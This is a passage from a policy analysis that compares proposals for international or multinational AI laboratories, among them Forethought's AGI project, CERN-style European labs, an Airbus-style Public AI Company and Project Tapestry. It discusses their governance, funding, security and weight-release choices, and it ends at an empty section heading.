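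MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives he considers realistic. Its main advantage over a US government project is that other countries would limit the power of any one leader, making an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. It would also be more legitimate and more likely to share the benefits. But it would be more bureaucratic, which could let competitors catch up or cause a fatal mistake, and more people would have access to its secrets.

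A joint project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly, and so to have more time to deal with dangers. Government involvement might also improve security. But a monopoly would concentrate power and could reduce innovation. MacAskill's version would need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments than a project led by the United Nations, and it would avoid deadlock in the Security Council. However, it would have less legitimacy, and if China stayed out, the two sides might race or fight.

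He thinks that democracies would check one another because each would fear losing power to the others, and because few democratic leaders want to become dictators. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a single government, but it depends on allies being willing to vote against the United States, which most of them rely on for defence.

MacAskill only tentatively prefers the international project. His main worries are that it has few precedents, might make poor decisions and could concentrate power more than regulated companies would. He also admits that the founding group leaves most of humanity underrepresented. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the paper, he says he has become more hesitant since writing it. He now gives more weight to two possibilities that would each weaken the case for a monopoly: that AI will speed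 up its own development less dramatically than he had feared, and that companies will make their systems safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Companies as partners

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" that would bring together companies as well as countries. He argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may now work for different firms, and that perhaps neither is helping the firm with the most capable model. Merging the firms' efforts would put the strongest experts on the most dangerous system and give that system a large enough lead to allow delays for safety.

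The work would proceed in four overlapping stages. Members would first design secure chips and data centres, because pooling their methods before then would expose them to theft. They would next test one another's models, speed up safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until after this to combine computing power and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute its benefits through hosted access, weaker models and perhaps open weights.

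Members would increase their commitments gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%. Contracts could also be written to take effect only once enough parties had signed, so that nobody had to go first. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, joined by the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and to form some kind of partnership with the European Union. He would address the question of China early, and he hopes every country will eventually take part.

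Brundage's list of members is close to MacAskill's, but companies have a very different role. In Forethought's design, governments own the project and hire a company to do the work. Other companies can buy shares and would have to stop frontier training outside it. In Brundage's design, competing companies gradually become a single effort, and outside projects need not be illegal at first. This avoids the need for a worldwide ban before the project has achieved anything. However, companies could keep their best methods to themselves while learning from everyone else, and they would need permission under competition law to cooperate so closely.

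The two also disagree about when to accelerate. MacAskill wants to fund much larger training runs fairly soon, to get ahead of competitors. Brundage puts this third, after security and safety. His order is more cautious, but the collaboration would have no clear lead during the first two stages, while its members' rivals and the members themselves could continue to advance.

Brundage suggests wider approval for more important decisions, public input on the model's behaviour, and perhaps some decision-makers chosen by lottery, but he does not give a voting formula. He wants to avoid rules that would let a country with a secret AI project use its vote to hold everyone else back. He is unsure about military uses and leaves commercial rights open, which are two of the first things governments and companies would ask about.

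### Why the leader would share its lead

Under both plans, the United States would give up some control of a technology in which it already leads. It has done this before with Intelsat, a joint satellite system. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, it committed to the system without serious pressure from its allies. European governments considered threatening to build their own, but they lacked the technology. The United States wanted a quick success in its contest with the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that would serve only rich countries.

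An American government might again want to win over other countries before a rival does, this time China rather than the Soviet Union. But it could offer them hosted access to American models without giving them votes in a consortium.

MacAskill lists several other benefits to the United States. The simplest is that other countries would share the cost. However, if the countries in good standing receive their 10% free, his figures imply that the United States would pay about 58% of the cost (52 of every 90 dollars) for only 52% of the profits. The project could also attract foreign researchers who would not help one country to dominate the world, and American researchers might accept strict security more readily if they worked for an international body.

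The most valuable benefit the allies could offer is probably a secure supply of chips. They could promise to supply the project first and not to sell to China. They could also threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, close their markets, or start a rival laboratory. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, though he acknowledges that many of these threats are far from what governments would consider today.

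He expects them to become more credible if leaders believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it could leave everyone else powerless. But the chip threat would be weakening at the same time. Withholding new ASML machines would reduce future production but would not disable chips already in American data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that American dependence could end once the country owns enough chips to develop AGI. The founding group also does not include Taiwan, so its members could not cut off the supply of finished chips on their own.

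MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, than if they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. But he thinks they are more likely to hold the more modest view. Supporters would therefore have to change American leaders' view of AI, and a government that came to expect an intelligence explosion might just as easily decide to build AGI alone.

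MacAskill's best answer is that he asks very little of the United States. It would still control most decisions, so modest benefits and weak threats might be enough to persuade it to join. But Washington has most reason to refuse the parts of the design that protect its allies. MacAskill concedes in a note that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" giving every founder off-switches. His milder alternative gives each founder a share of the chips and the power to destroy that share. An ally could then withdraw its contribution, but the United States would keep its chips and could carry on.

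Brundage also gives companies reasons to join. A company that fears harsh regulation or nationalisation might prefer a collaboration it could help shape, and suppliers of chips and energy would gain customers. When asked whether the United States would act alone under Donald Trump, he replies that Trump likes making deals and that the administration's position was still uncertain. His gradual commitments are a more practical way to begin, since a company could share 1% of its computing power without endangering its position. Later commitments would be harder, because the leader would have to share the methods that keep it ahead while its partners would have less to offer in return.

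## A European laboratory on the model of CERN

European states could build a laboratory of their own without persuading the United States to share its lead. Most plans for one borrow the name of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the American scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017. Two of the most active campaigners since then have been CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Both want Europe to pool its money and bring top researchers together in one place. They disagree about who should pay for the laboratory, who should govern it and what it should keep secret, and therefore about how closely it should follow CERN.

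### How CERN works

In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert traces CERN to a proposal the French physicist Louis de Broglie made in December 1949. The treaty that created it took effect nearly five years later, in September 1954.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the organisation to fundamental research. It rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states also agree to share scientific information with one another, but no state has to disclose anything it thinks would harm its security.

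Each member state sends up to two delegates to a governing council and has one vote. A simple majority settles most questions, but budgets, new programmes and the choice of a director-general need a two-thirds majority. Members must agree unanimously to admit a new state, which then pays extra towards equipment the others have already bought. Two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

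Contributions to CERN depend on national income, averaged over three years. CERN's *2026 Annual Contributions* lists 25 member states paying a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% and Estonia 0.17%, but their votes count equally. If every member votes, the 13 smallest contributors can form a simple majority while paying 12.5% of the total. The 17 smallest pay less than 23%, and they could adopt a budget over the objections of the other eight.

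Germany contributes the most to CERN's budget but has one vote, like every other member state, whereas Intelsat and Forethought's proposed AGI project both give the largest contributor the most votes. Germany probably accepts an equal vote because it has little to lose in any single decision. German physicists can use CERN's results however Germany voted, and a decision about an accelerator is unlikely to leave the country much poorer or less safe.

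### What CAIRNE would copy

CAIRNE's founders began campaigning for a CERN for AI in 2017. According to Rüland, in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, they thought that European AI research was too fragmented and had too little hardware to catch up with the United States and China. Hoos and Irgens, the confederation's chair and deputy chair, now list six attributes that explain CERN's success and that a laboratory worthy of the name would need:

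1. Governments create it by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. No company, single state or outside body such as the European Commission controls it, and all of its money is public.
3. Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. Its funding is large, stable and guaranteed by the treaty for longer than most political plans last.
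5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
6. Researchers from every member country work there for a time and take what they learn back home.

Hoos and Irgens conclude that the European Commission's own AI programmes, which it has likened to a CERN for AI, do not qualify.

The fourth attribute relies on the treaty more than its text justifies. It barred states from leaving only for its first seven years, until 1961. A member can now leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, unless it has accepted a minimum period for a particular programme. Members have probably stayed because their physicists would otherwise lose access to a machine that no member could easily afford alone.

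The list also leaves out CERN's duty to publish and its ban on military work, although CAIRNE's other statements point towards open research. In an earlier article, *Europe needs a CERN for artificial intelligence*, Irgens and Hoos asked for a laboratory that is responsible to the public and makes its benefits available across industry and society. *CERN for AI*, which CAIRNE published under its former name, CLAIRE, calls for publicly owned computing and "pre-competitive" development, the stage before companies turn research into rival products. So CAIRNE wants close links with industry but doesn't want industry's money to influence the laboratory's decisions.

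Europe's existing intergovernmental research organisations have also argued for openness. EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) presents their position on a proposed European AI research council and offers their long experience of publishing results and data freely. But none of CAIRNE's six attributes specifies who would hold a model's weights, or what the laboratory should do with a model too dangerous to publish.

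### The Centre's laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations starts with a laboratory modelled on CERN. It published its first report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), in September 2024, when it was still called the International Center for Future Generations. The report covered the laboratory's purpose, security and computing needs and left its governance for later. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then proposed an institution in some detail.

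The laboratory's mission would be to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many kinds of task and that people have good reason to rely on. It would run between three and ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour and tools for examining what happens inside a model. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe against trying to beat American companies by using the same methods. They suspect the companies copy one another and so share the same weaknesses. The laboratory would still train large models, partly for their economic value and partly because its researchers would need the experience.

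Petropoulos and colleagues borrow much of the laboratory's internal organisation from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A director would have wide freedom to run each programme for five to seven years, and the laboratory would count as a success even if only about one programme in ten met its goal. At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, because otherwise the money might shift to work with quicker results.

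Universities and companies across Europe could do much of this work, while permanent teams at a central site would handle sensitive projects. This is politically useful because more countries would receive research money without the laboratory dividing up its most important work.

**Membership.** The founders would be members of the EU and the European Economic Area (which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get hosted products and non-sensitive research. Admitting a new member would require a supermajority of the full members and a supermajority of the founders. The founders would still have to negotiate the threshold. A state that shared technology without permission or deliberately obstructed the laboratory could lose its votes, then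 its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership.

**Control.** Each state would have one political representative on a governing board. Votes could depend partly on how much a state had invested, though the proposal contains no formula. The board would appoint the director and decide on major releases but stay out of daily management. Two expert boards would advise it:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose. It would audit strategic decisions, publish some of its findings and write a plan for adding new safeguards as models became more capable.
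- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to expand a programme or release a model. It would also help to write the laboratory's safety and security rules and audit how well staff followed them.

Neither board could stop a release. The governments' representatives would choose the first members of both boards, and later members would need their approval. No formal outside body would oversee the representatives. This keeps elected governments in charge, which is what Petropoulos and colleagues want. But if most of those governments wanted to use a model quickly, the experts could do little except publish their objections, and they might not be able to publish all of them.

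The Centre for Future Generations asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the legal forms of six existing institutions, including CERN. The Good Lobby recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between public and private members, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can take money from the EU, states and companies, develop commercial products, set its own salaries and distribute profits.

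A Joint Undertaking can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the one that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. The Centre therefore rejects CERN's legal form, a treaty between governments, as too slow.

EuroHPC is a mixed precedent, however. EU auditors reported that it had only 36 staff in 2023. The Centre blames restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself and an unclear division of responsibility between its board and its director, both of which a new body could avoid. Membership for countries outside the EU may be harder to settle. Britain joined EuroHPC through its association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. If Britain, Switzerland and Canada joined the AI laboratory in the same way, their place might depend on their wider relations with the EU, which would make them less than equal founders.

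**Companies.** The EU, national governments and selected companies would provide most of the initial money. Companies could also pay for particular programmes and receive part of the intellectual property, but they would advise on governance without a vote. Juijn and colleagues want the companies' data, engineers and skill at turning research into products. They also recognise that a partner might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and want companies screened before the laboratory accepts their money.

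**Security and release.** Most research would take place in an open tier, protected against amateurs and opportunistic hackers. Models above set risk thresholds would move to an upper tier, along with work on cyber defence and intelligence. This tier would tightly restrict how weights are stored and test staff for integrity. Juijn and colleagues would protect it at Levels 3 and 4 of RAND's five-level scale. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading intelligence services but not their top-priority ones, and a European frontier model could well become a top priority. The report allows for Level 5 later.

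The Centre would release each model in one of three ways, depending on how dangerous it is. It would publish the weights of the safest models and license the weights of more dangerous ones to vetted companies in return for research funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and offer only hosted access to them. Licensing looks like the weakest part of this plan, since every licence would put another copy of a dangerous model at risk of theft.

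Juijn and colleagues suggest that members share the laboratory's income somewhat like shareholders, under rules that favour smaller countries but still reward larger ones for investing more. Members could spend the money on research or use it to lower taxes. The reports give no method for calculating the shares, so a government could not yet work out what it would get for its contribution.

### Where the two camps part

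CAIRNE's laboratory would count as a success if it produced good science and sent skilled people home to every member country. The Centre also wants products and better cyber defence from the first day, so its version would need companies as customers and partners early on. Much of their disagreement about money follows from this difference.

CAIRNE's worry about private money is reasonable even though the Centre would give companies no vote, because a company could still influence the laboratory's research by choosing which programmes to fund. But relying on public money alone would also restrict the laboratory. The Centre's proposed budget is around eight times what CERN's members contribute each year, and governments that will pay for an accelerator may not pay that much for an AI laboratory.

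They also disagree about how openly political the institution should be. CAIRNE would give each country a scientific delegate and a political one. Petropoulos and colleagues want only political representatives, because AI already matters so much to governments that a neutral appearance would just encourage them to exert influence behind the scenes. They are probably right about how governments would behave, but scientists would have no place on the body that makes the final decisions, and the two advisory boards only partly make up for that.

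Secrecy is the hardest difference to resolve. CAIRNE could accept some private money with strict safeguards, and the Centre could accept a treaty if governments signed one quickly. But a laboratory that promises to publish its work cannot also promise to keep its most capable models closed. The Centre tries to do both with two tiers, which would work as long as most useful research stayed in the open tier. As models became more capable, more of the laboratory's most valuable work would presumably move to the closed tier.

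### How far the comparison with CERN holds

The economic argument for CERN applies fairly well to frontier AI. European countries pooled their money because none could match the superpowers in particle physics alone, and the fixed cost of training a frontier model is a similar reason to do so.

ELLIS, a rival European network, wanted several linked centres, modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. According to Rüland, its members and other critics objected that AI researchers, unlike physicists with a collider, do not need all their computing power in one place. Rüland says ELLIS also had no interest in helping a competitor for limited EU funds. Rüland also notes that supporters of the biology laboratory had once promoted it as a CERN for biology.

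Juijn and colleagues answer that chips have to exchange data very quickly during a large training run, so spreading them across every member country would waste too much of their computing power. They would allow up to five well-connected sites. This is a good answer for a laboratory that trains frontier models. But researchers who test new ideas on smaller models can work on separate computers, so the ELLIS objection is stronger against a laboratory devoted mainly to science.

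The comparison with CERN is much weaker for results. When physicists at CERN confirmed the Higgs boson, they could publish everything, because no state could quickly turn the particle into a weapon and no company could sell it. A frontier model is a product as soon as training ends and also has military uses, so its owners have two reasons not to share it.

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989. It has had enormous commercial value, and campaigners for a CERN for AI often cite it as proof of what such a laboratory can do. But Juijn and colleagues also complain that the economic benefits of the internet largely went to other parts of the world. If Europe wants a joint laboratory to make it richer and less dependent, the Web is a better argument for copying CERN's concentration of talent than for copying its openness.

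CERN's members also cannot take the accelerator with them if they leave. Physicists go home with data and experience, and a departing state loses its place at the accelerator. CERN could therefore do without rules on custody, but an AI laboratory would need them because its members might leave with copies of the weights.

The convention's security exception would also matter far more in an AI laboratory than at CERN. CERN's members can withhold sensitive information without much harm to particle research, but in an AI laboratory the same exception might cover the training methods that members had joined to share. A ban on military work would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

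Elliot Jones assessed the idea in a chapter of *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the London policy institute Chatham House. Jones mostly considers an international institute for AI safety research, which would study the leading models rather than build them. He thinks it could make useful technical contributions and give the public an alternative to research by private companies. Giving each state one vote, as CERN does, could help protect the institute from capture by a single government or industry.

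However, the institute would depend on companies for information about their best models, and the companies would want to keep their data and methods private. Copying those models for tests might also expose them to theft. The institute's researchers would be further from where new dangers first appear, and some risks become visible only once people use a system in daily life. Jones adds that tension between the United States and China may make a new international body harder to start than it was after the Second World War, though this matters less for a purely European one. He concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible model for some safety research, but could turn out "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

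Proponents reply that companies do too little work that benefits everyone, such as building shared tests, auditing tools and data sets for detecting bias. A public laboratory could also attract researchers who do not want to work for a technology company. Hoos has called it a "beacon" for talent from around the world. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has also argued for doing safety research in a controlled setting without pressure to make a profit.

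These replies support a public safety laboratory, but they don't solve the problem of access to the companies' models. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the laboratory build advanced models itself, so that its researchers would have full access to at least one family of models. But the laboratory would then need far more money than a safety institute, and it would have valuable secrets of its own to protect.

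European governments would therefore be choosing between two different institutions. A laboratory for safety research and training could keep most of CERN's rules, including equal votes and open publication, but its members would still depend on other people's frontier models. A laboratory that built its own frontier models would have to settle ownership, secrecy and commercial rights among states and companies that might later compete, which CERN has rarely had to do.

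## A laboratory of middle powers on the model of Airbus

Unlike CERN, a laboratory that sells a frontier model would need customers. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Public AI network, argues that a CERN for AI would have too little access to capital and the wrong incentives for making something people want to use. It proposes copying Airbus instead, with members from Asia and North America as well as Europe.

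### How governments built Airbus

By the late 1960s two American companies, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, dominated the market for jet airliners outside the Soviet bloc. Several European firms could design good aircraft but struggled to sell enough to recover their development costs. In 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to build the A300 together. Britain pulled out in April 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would make money, and the other two carried on.

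France's Aérospatiale and West Germany's Deutsche Airbus set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970, each holding half. It was an "economic interest grouping", a form in French law that lets companies run a joint business while each keeps its own factories and accounts. Spain's CASA joined the following year with 4.2%. The British firm Hawker Siddeley, which had designed the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor at its own risk. Its role allowed Britain to rejoin in 1979, when the state-owned British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, took a 20% share and the French and German shares fell to 37.9% each. In an AI laboratory, a member that had contributed only money or chips would be easier to replace than the firm that designed Airbus's wings.

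At Airbus, France handled the avionics and final assembly, Germany built the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. This kept skilled jobs in every member country, but it also made Airbus's owners its main suppliers. A partner could earn more by charging a high price for its own part than by helping to make the whole aircraft cheaper, and Airbus's managers could not reliably find out what the part had cost to make.

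Governments lent Airbus much of the money to develop its aircraft, and Airbus repaid them with a levy on each aircraft it sold. Suppose a state lends $900 million and sets the levy at $3 million. Ignoring interest, the state gets its money back after 300 sales, but loses a third of the loan if Airbus sells only 200. The United States complained that such loans were subsidies, and a 1992 transatlantic agreement limited them to a third of an aircraft's development cost.

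In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into one group, EADS. The following year, thirty years after its founding, Airbus became a single company, owned 80% by EADS and 20% by Britain's BAE Systems. It could finally manage the factories as one business. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

### What the AI version borrows

Tan and colleagues want to copy Airbus's small founding group, public money, use of existing national firms and division of labour. They reject permanent national quotas because member governments will want to favour their own companies. The legal form could be an Airbus-style merger, a co-operative like the early Visa or a loose federation, though they think something bespoke is most likely.

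The proposals mention long-term loans as one way to fund the laboratory, but not loans repaid through a levy on sales. Such loans would be hard to adapt from aircraft to AI. An airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year or two, so the levy would have to recover the money before a better model arrived.

Tan and colleagues list several differences between the two industries. Airliners had few buyers, many of them national airlines, so governments could help guarantee demand. AI services have hundreds of millions of users, and new models appear every few months. They conclude that governments will have to help mainly on the supply side, with compute, talent and models. These differences weaken the analogy more than they acknowledge. The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold slowly for several years, and Airbus survived because its owners could wait.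 By the brief's figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% even in France.

### The Public AI Company

Tan and colleagues call their laboratory the Public AI Company. They name Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland as possible members. Each would choose a "national entity" with strong political backing and real skill in some part of AI development. This entity might be a private company such as Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a regional alliance. Tan and colleagues advise starting with four laboratories rather than twenty, and think two would be enough for a pilot.

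The entities would share pre-training, the most expensive stage of training, which turns large amounts of general data into a base model. They would also pool compute and sell access under one brand. Each would then do its own post-training, the cheaper stage that adapts a base model to a language or a kind of work, and run the result in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the entities to national airlines such as Iberia, which own and operate the aircraft that Airbus sells.

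Governments could buy shares, promise in advance to buy the service, or give the entities access to public data and supercomputers. Much of the hardware is already on its way, since, according to the brief, the G7 countries committed more than $18 billion to public AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025.

A country could also run its entity as a public utility. A regulator would let the entity earn a fixed return on its computers, and the entity would have to offer everyone affordable access. If a cluster cost $300 million, and the regulator let the entity recover that in equal parts over three years plus 8% a year on the unrecovered balance, the entity could charge $124 million in the first year and $108 million in the third, on top of running costs. Chips age too quickly for their cost to be spread over decades, as a power company would do with a dam.

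The pilot would need ten people for three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Tan and colleagues price at roughly $150,000. It would use existing open models to test whether the laboratories can work together and whether anyone wants the service. It would reveal little about building a frontier model, since the leading training run of 2025 cost more than 3,000 times as much. The brief gives no date or budget for building one. It predicts that a consortium backed by several middle powers would "immediately become a global contender", which is hard to reconcile with its advice to begin by creating demand for other people's models.

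On governance, Tan and colleagues are clearer about the dangers than about the rules. They want milestones, a plan for closing the company if it does not deliver, and managers who are free to make commercial decisions. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project, as a warning about the harm national politics can do. But they propose no voting rule, and avoiding quotas does not settle which country gets the most prestigious work on the next model.

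Joshua Tan and Brookings Institution fellow Jacob Taylor described the plan in more detail in an article for the Taipei Times in October 2025. The laboratory would pre-train and give away a family of open-source base models. Participating laboratories and companies could then move up to 70% of their pre-training budgets to post-training, distribution and new uses.

That saving conflicts with the goal of building a bigger model. If four laboratories each spend $100 million on pre-training and each saves 70%, they have $120 million left for the joint run, only $20 million more than one of them spends now. Governments would have to supply nearly all the extra money for a frontier model.

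Taylor and Tan's practical example is Apertus, a Swiss open model that computer centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia help make available worldwide. This is good evidence that organisations can share the work of running a model, but little evidence that they can train one together, because the Swiss trained it. Their paper *AI Multilateralism* outlines a 36-month path for a small coalition, with pilots in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and monitoring for biological threats. These pilots would be useful even if the coalition never reached the frontier.

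### The Blueprint's case that it can be done

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo by Abecassis and colleagues, argues more fully that middle powers have what a frontier laboratory needs. Its 29 authors include Bengio and Hoos, who chairs CAIRNE. The memo adapts a table from *Airbus for AI* that compares ways of obtaining frontier AI, and adds a multinational partnership, the only option it rates highly in every column.

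Abecassis and colleagues begin with compute. The memo's chart shows the G7 countries other than the United States with the equivalent of only 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. But Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was already running with 24,000 chips, and the European Union planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. They think these machines could probably produce frontier models within a few years if governments coordinated them, though keeping up would take much more investment. The plan depends on American companies continuing to sell the chips. Governments would also have to give one joint project priority over the researchers and firms expecting to use the machines.

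Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years at Google in California, and it doesn't show how many of the 87 would move. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" a large share of them with high salaries and a responsible project under collective control. They are right that many researchers dislike the secrecy of the leading companies, but the memo has no evidence on how many would leave for that reason.

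Data is a smaller obstacle, because most of what developers need is public. The expensive part is paying experts to label examples and correct a model's answers. Members could share that cost and add data from their own governments and industries. American companies can hire experts too, so any advantage in data would have to come from records that members hold and outsiders cannot buy.

The argument about technical strategy is the most contested. Abecassis and colleagues would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs rather than match American spending, and would concentrate on general abilities such as reasoning, planning and trustworthiness. They point to Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the leading models for less money. Leicht takes the opposite view in *The Moonshot*, arguing that a middle power that wants real independence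 must "compete on what we know to work", and that anything else is for show. A selective bet is sensible for a laboratory that can withstand its failure, but a government that needs assured access to a frontier model would be relying on a breakthrough that might not come.

Finally, Abecassis and colleagues expect demand for reliable AI. Industries where mistakes are expensive want to control and trust their tools, and countries with strong data protection and courts could be trusted suppliers. This is plausible, but the memo does not estimate what those customers would pay. If companies make their own systems safe for commercial reasons, as MacAskill now thinks they might, the laboratory would lose much of what sets it apart.

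The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states. Its appointed leaders could act without waiting for consensus. Founding members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and other countries could join as research partners.

The founders would still have to choose between licensing, central hosting and open release, and their choice affects several of the memo's other promises. The memo offers members' industries "privileged" access to the model, which open release would make impossible. It also calls for rules to protect industrial secrets that the members develop together, since leading laboratories rely more on secrecy than on patents. Central hosting would protect those secrets best, but every member except the host would again depend on someone else's machines. Licensing could give each member its own copy, but only if the licence allowed it to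 run the model at home and keep doing so after a dispute, which the memo does not discuss.

### Project Tapestry

A coalition could avoid some of these problems by training the model at several sites instead of one. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes early work on this by GENCI, France's national agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, has a more ambitious project called Project Tapestry. The project's chief scientific adviser is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. In its launch statement, the AI Alliance argued that open weights have widened access to AI but left decisions about training with a few institutions.

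About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026 to plan Project Tapestry. AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris* describes a repeating cycle in which each participant receives a shared base model, continues to train it on local data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The project reviews these changes, combines them into a new base model and sends it to the participants.

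Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56, and training in Australia lowers it to 0.48. A simple average would set it to 0.52, and the project would average every other weight the same way. The designers plan to go beyond simple averaging by keeping a history of every contribution so that reviewers can undo a bad one.

Participants could publish their data, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep it at home and send back only the changes to the model's weights, or use it solely for their own version of the model. Even when data stays at home, the weight changes can sometimes reveal what the model learned from. The technical edition of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* assigns the study of such leaks to a provisional work group.

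Each participant would own its national or industrial derivative, a version adapted to its needs. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should lose what they have because somebody else changed their strategy. The design achieves this for models that participants have already received, but it cannot guarantee that reviewers will accept a participant's changes or that there will be a next model. For both, participants would have to rely on the consortium's governance, which the Alliance was still working out.

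Tapestry is also not yet a consortium of states. Its participants are mainly universities, companies and non-profits, and people from the American chip makers Nvidia and AMD attended the workshop. India has gone furthest. In June, the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen, which builds AI with support from the government's India AI Mission, would anchor India's part in the project.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* had completed one set of trials by the end of November 2026, according to its main page. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights but no training data. When a site lost its connection, the others kept working. Combining the weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its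 data first, and took in only a couple of the Australian site's updates.

The loss from combining weights less often supports the Centre for Future Generations' view that separated sites waste computing power. The imbalance between India and Australia also matters for any coalition of unequal states, because the best-equipped member may finish before it has learned much from the rest.

The trials also cast doubt on how easily countries can adapt a shared model. Further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. In June the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, but a government that wants a model to reflect its culture in open-ended use would need stronger evidence.

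Tapestry planned to begin with an existing open model and later move to its own. Its first base model, a small one trained from scratch, was due by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort would begin in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project had enough compute, data and money.

### Whether to publish the weights

Taylor and Tan propose publishing the joint model's weights, and the AI Alliance describes Tapestry's shared model as open. Publishing the weights would give non-members access to the model, and members would not have to guard them after release.

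Ukraine's experience shows how useful open weights can be to an outsider. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that the country chose Gemma, whose weights Google publishes, for its national language model because it wanted to own the layer that adapts Gemma. Ukraine did not have to pay for the original training or join an institution.

But a country also needs the means to run the model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that only a few actors can supply the compute, post-training, deployment and oversight a model needs, and they want public infrastructure alongside open models. Without it, a poor country might download the consortium's model and be unable to offer it to its people, while the largest American cloud companies could start selling access to it within days. European and Asian taxpayers would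 then have paid to develop a product sold by the companies they wanted to depend on less.

Public infrastructure also gives a state the best reason to pay to join. Members would get a working service, shared expertise and influence over which languages and data go into training. Still, a state that already has good data centres could download the same weights without paying anything towards the model. The laboratory could give members the weights six months early, but it would then have to guard them during the months when frontier weights are most valuable to a thief.

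Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers keep the market competitive by pooling money and talent in an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. Members would benefit if this forced the leading companies to keep their prices down, even if non-members benefited too. This makes free-riding more tolerable but does not end it, since every state would still prefer that others paid.

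The risk of misuse is harder to address, and Taylor and Tan do not discuss it in their article. In the earlier brief, Tan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors assess this risk at national entities that operate as utilities. The auditors could find a dangerous weakness and have the entity fix its own service, but nobody could fix or withdraw copies of a model that users had already downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations proposes keeping the most dangerous models closed, which would avoid this problem.

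The issue is likely to arise. Abecassis and colleagues note that some closed models have already passed the risk thresholds at which developers add stronger protection for the weights. They expect security agencies in the leading AI states to oppose open releases, and French or Japanese agencies would have the same reason to object to the open release of a joint model once it was equally capable.

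Publishing the model is less dangerous if the laboratory stays behind the frontier, as Silicon Continent proposes. Other developers may already have published models of similar ability, so one more would add little risk, but members would also gain less from it because they could use the existing models for free. The Blueprint calls for a model at the frontier, which would be worth much more to members but hardest to publish safely.

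## The case against building a joint laboratory

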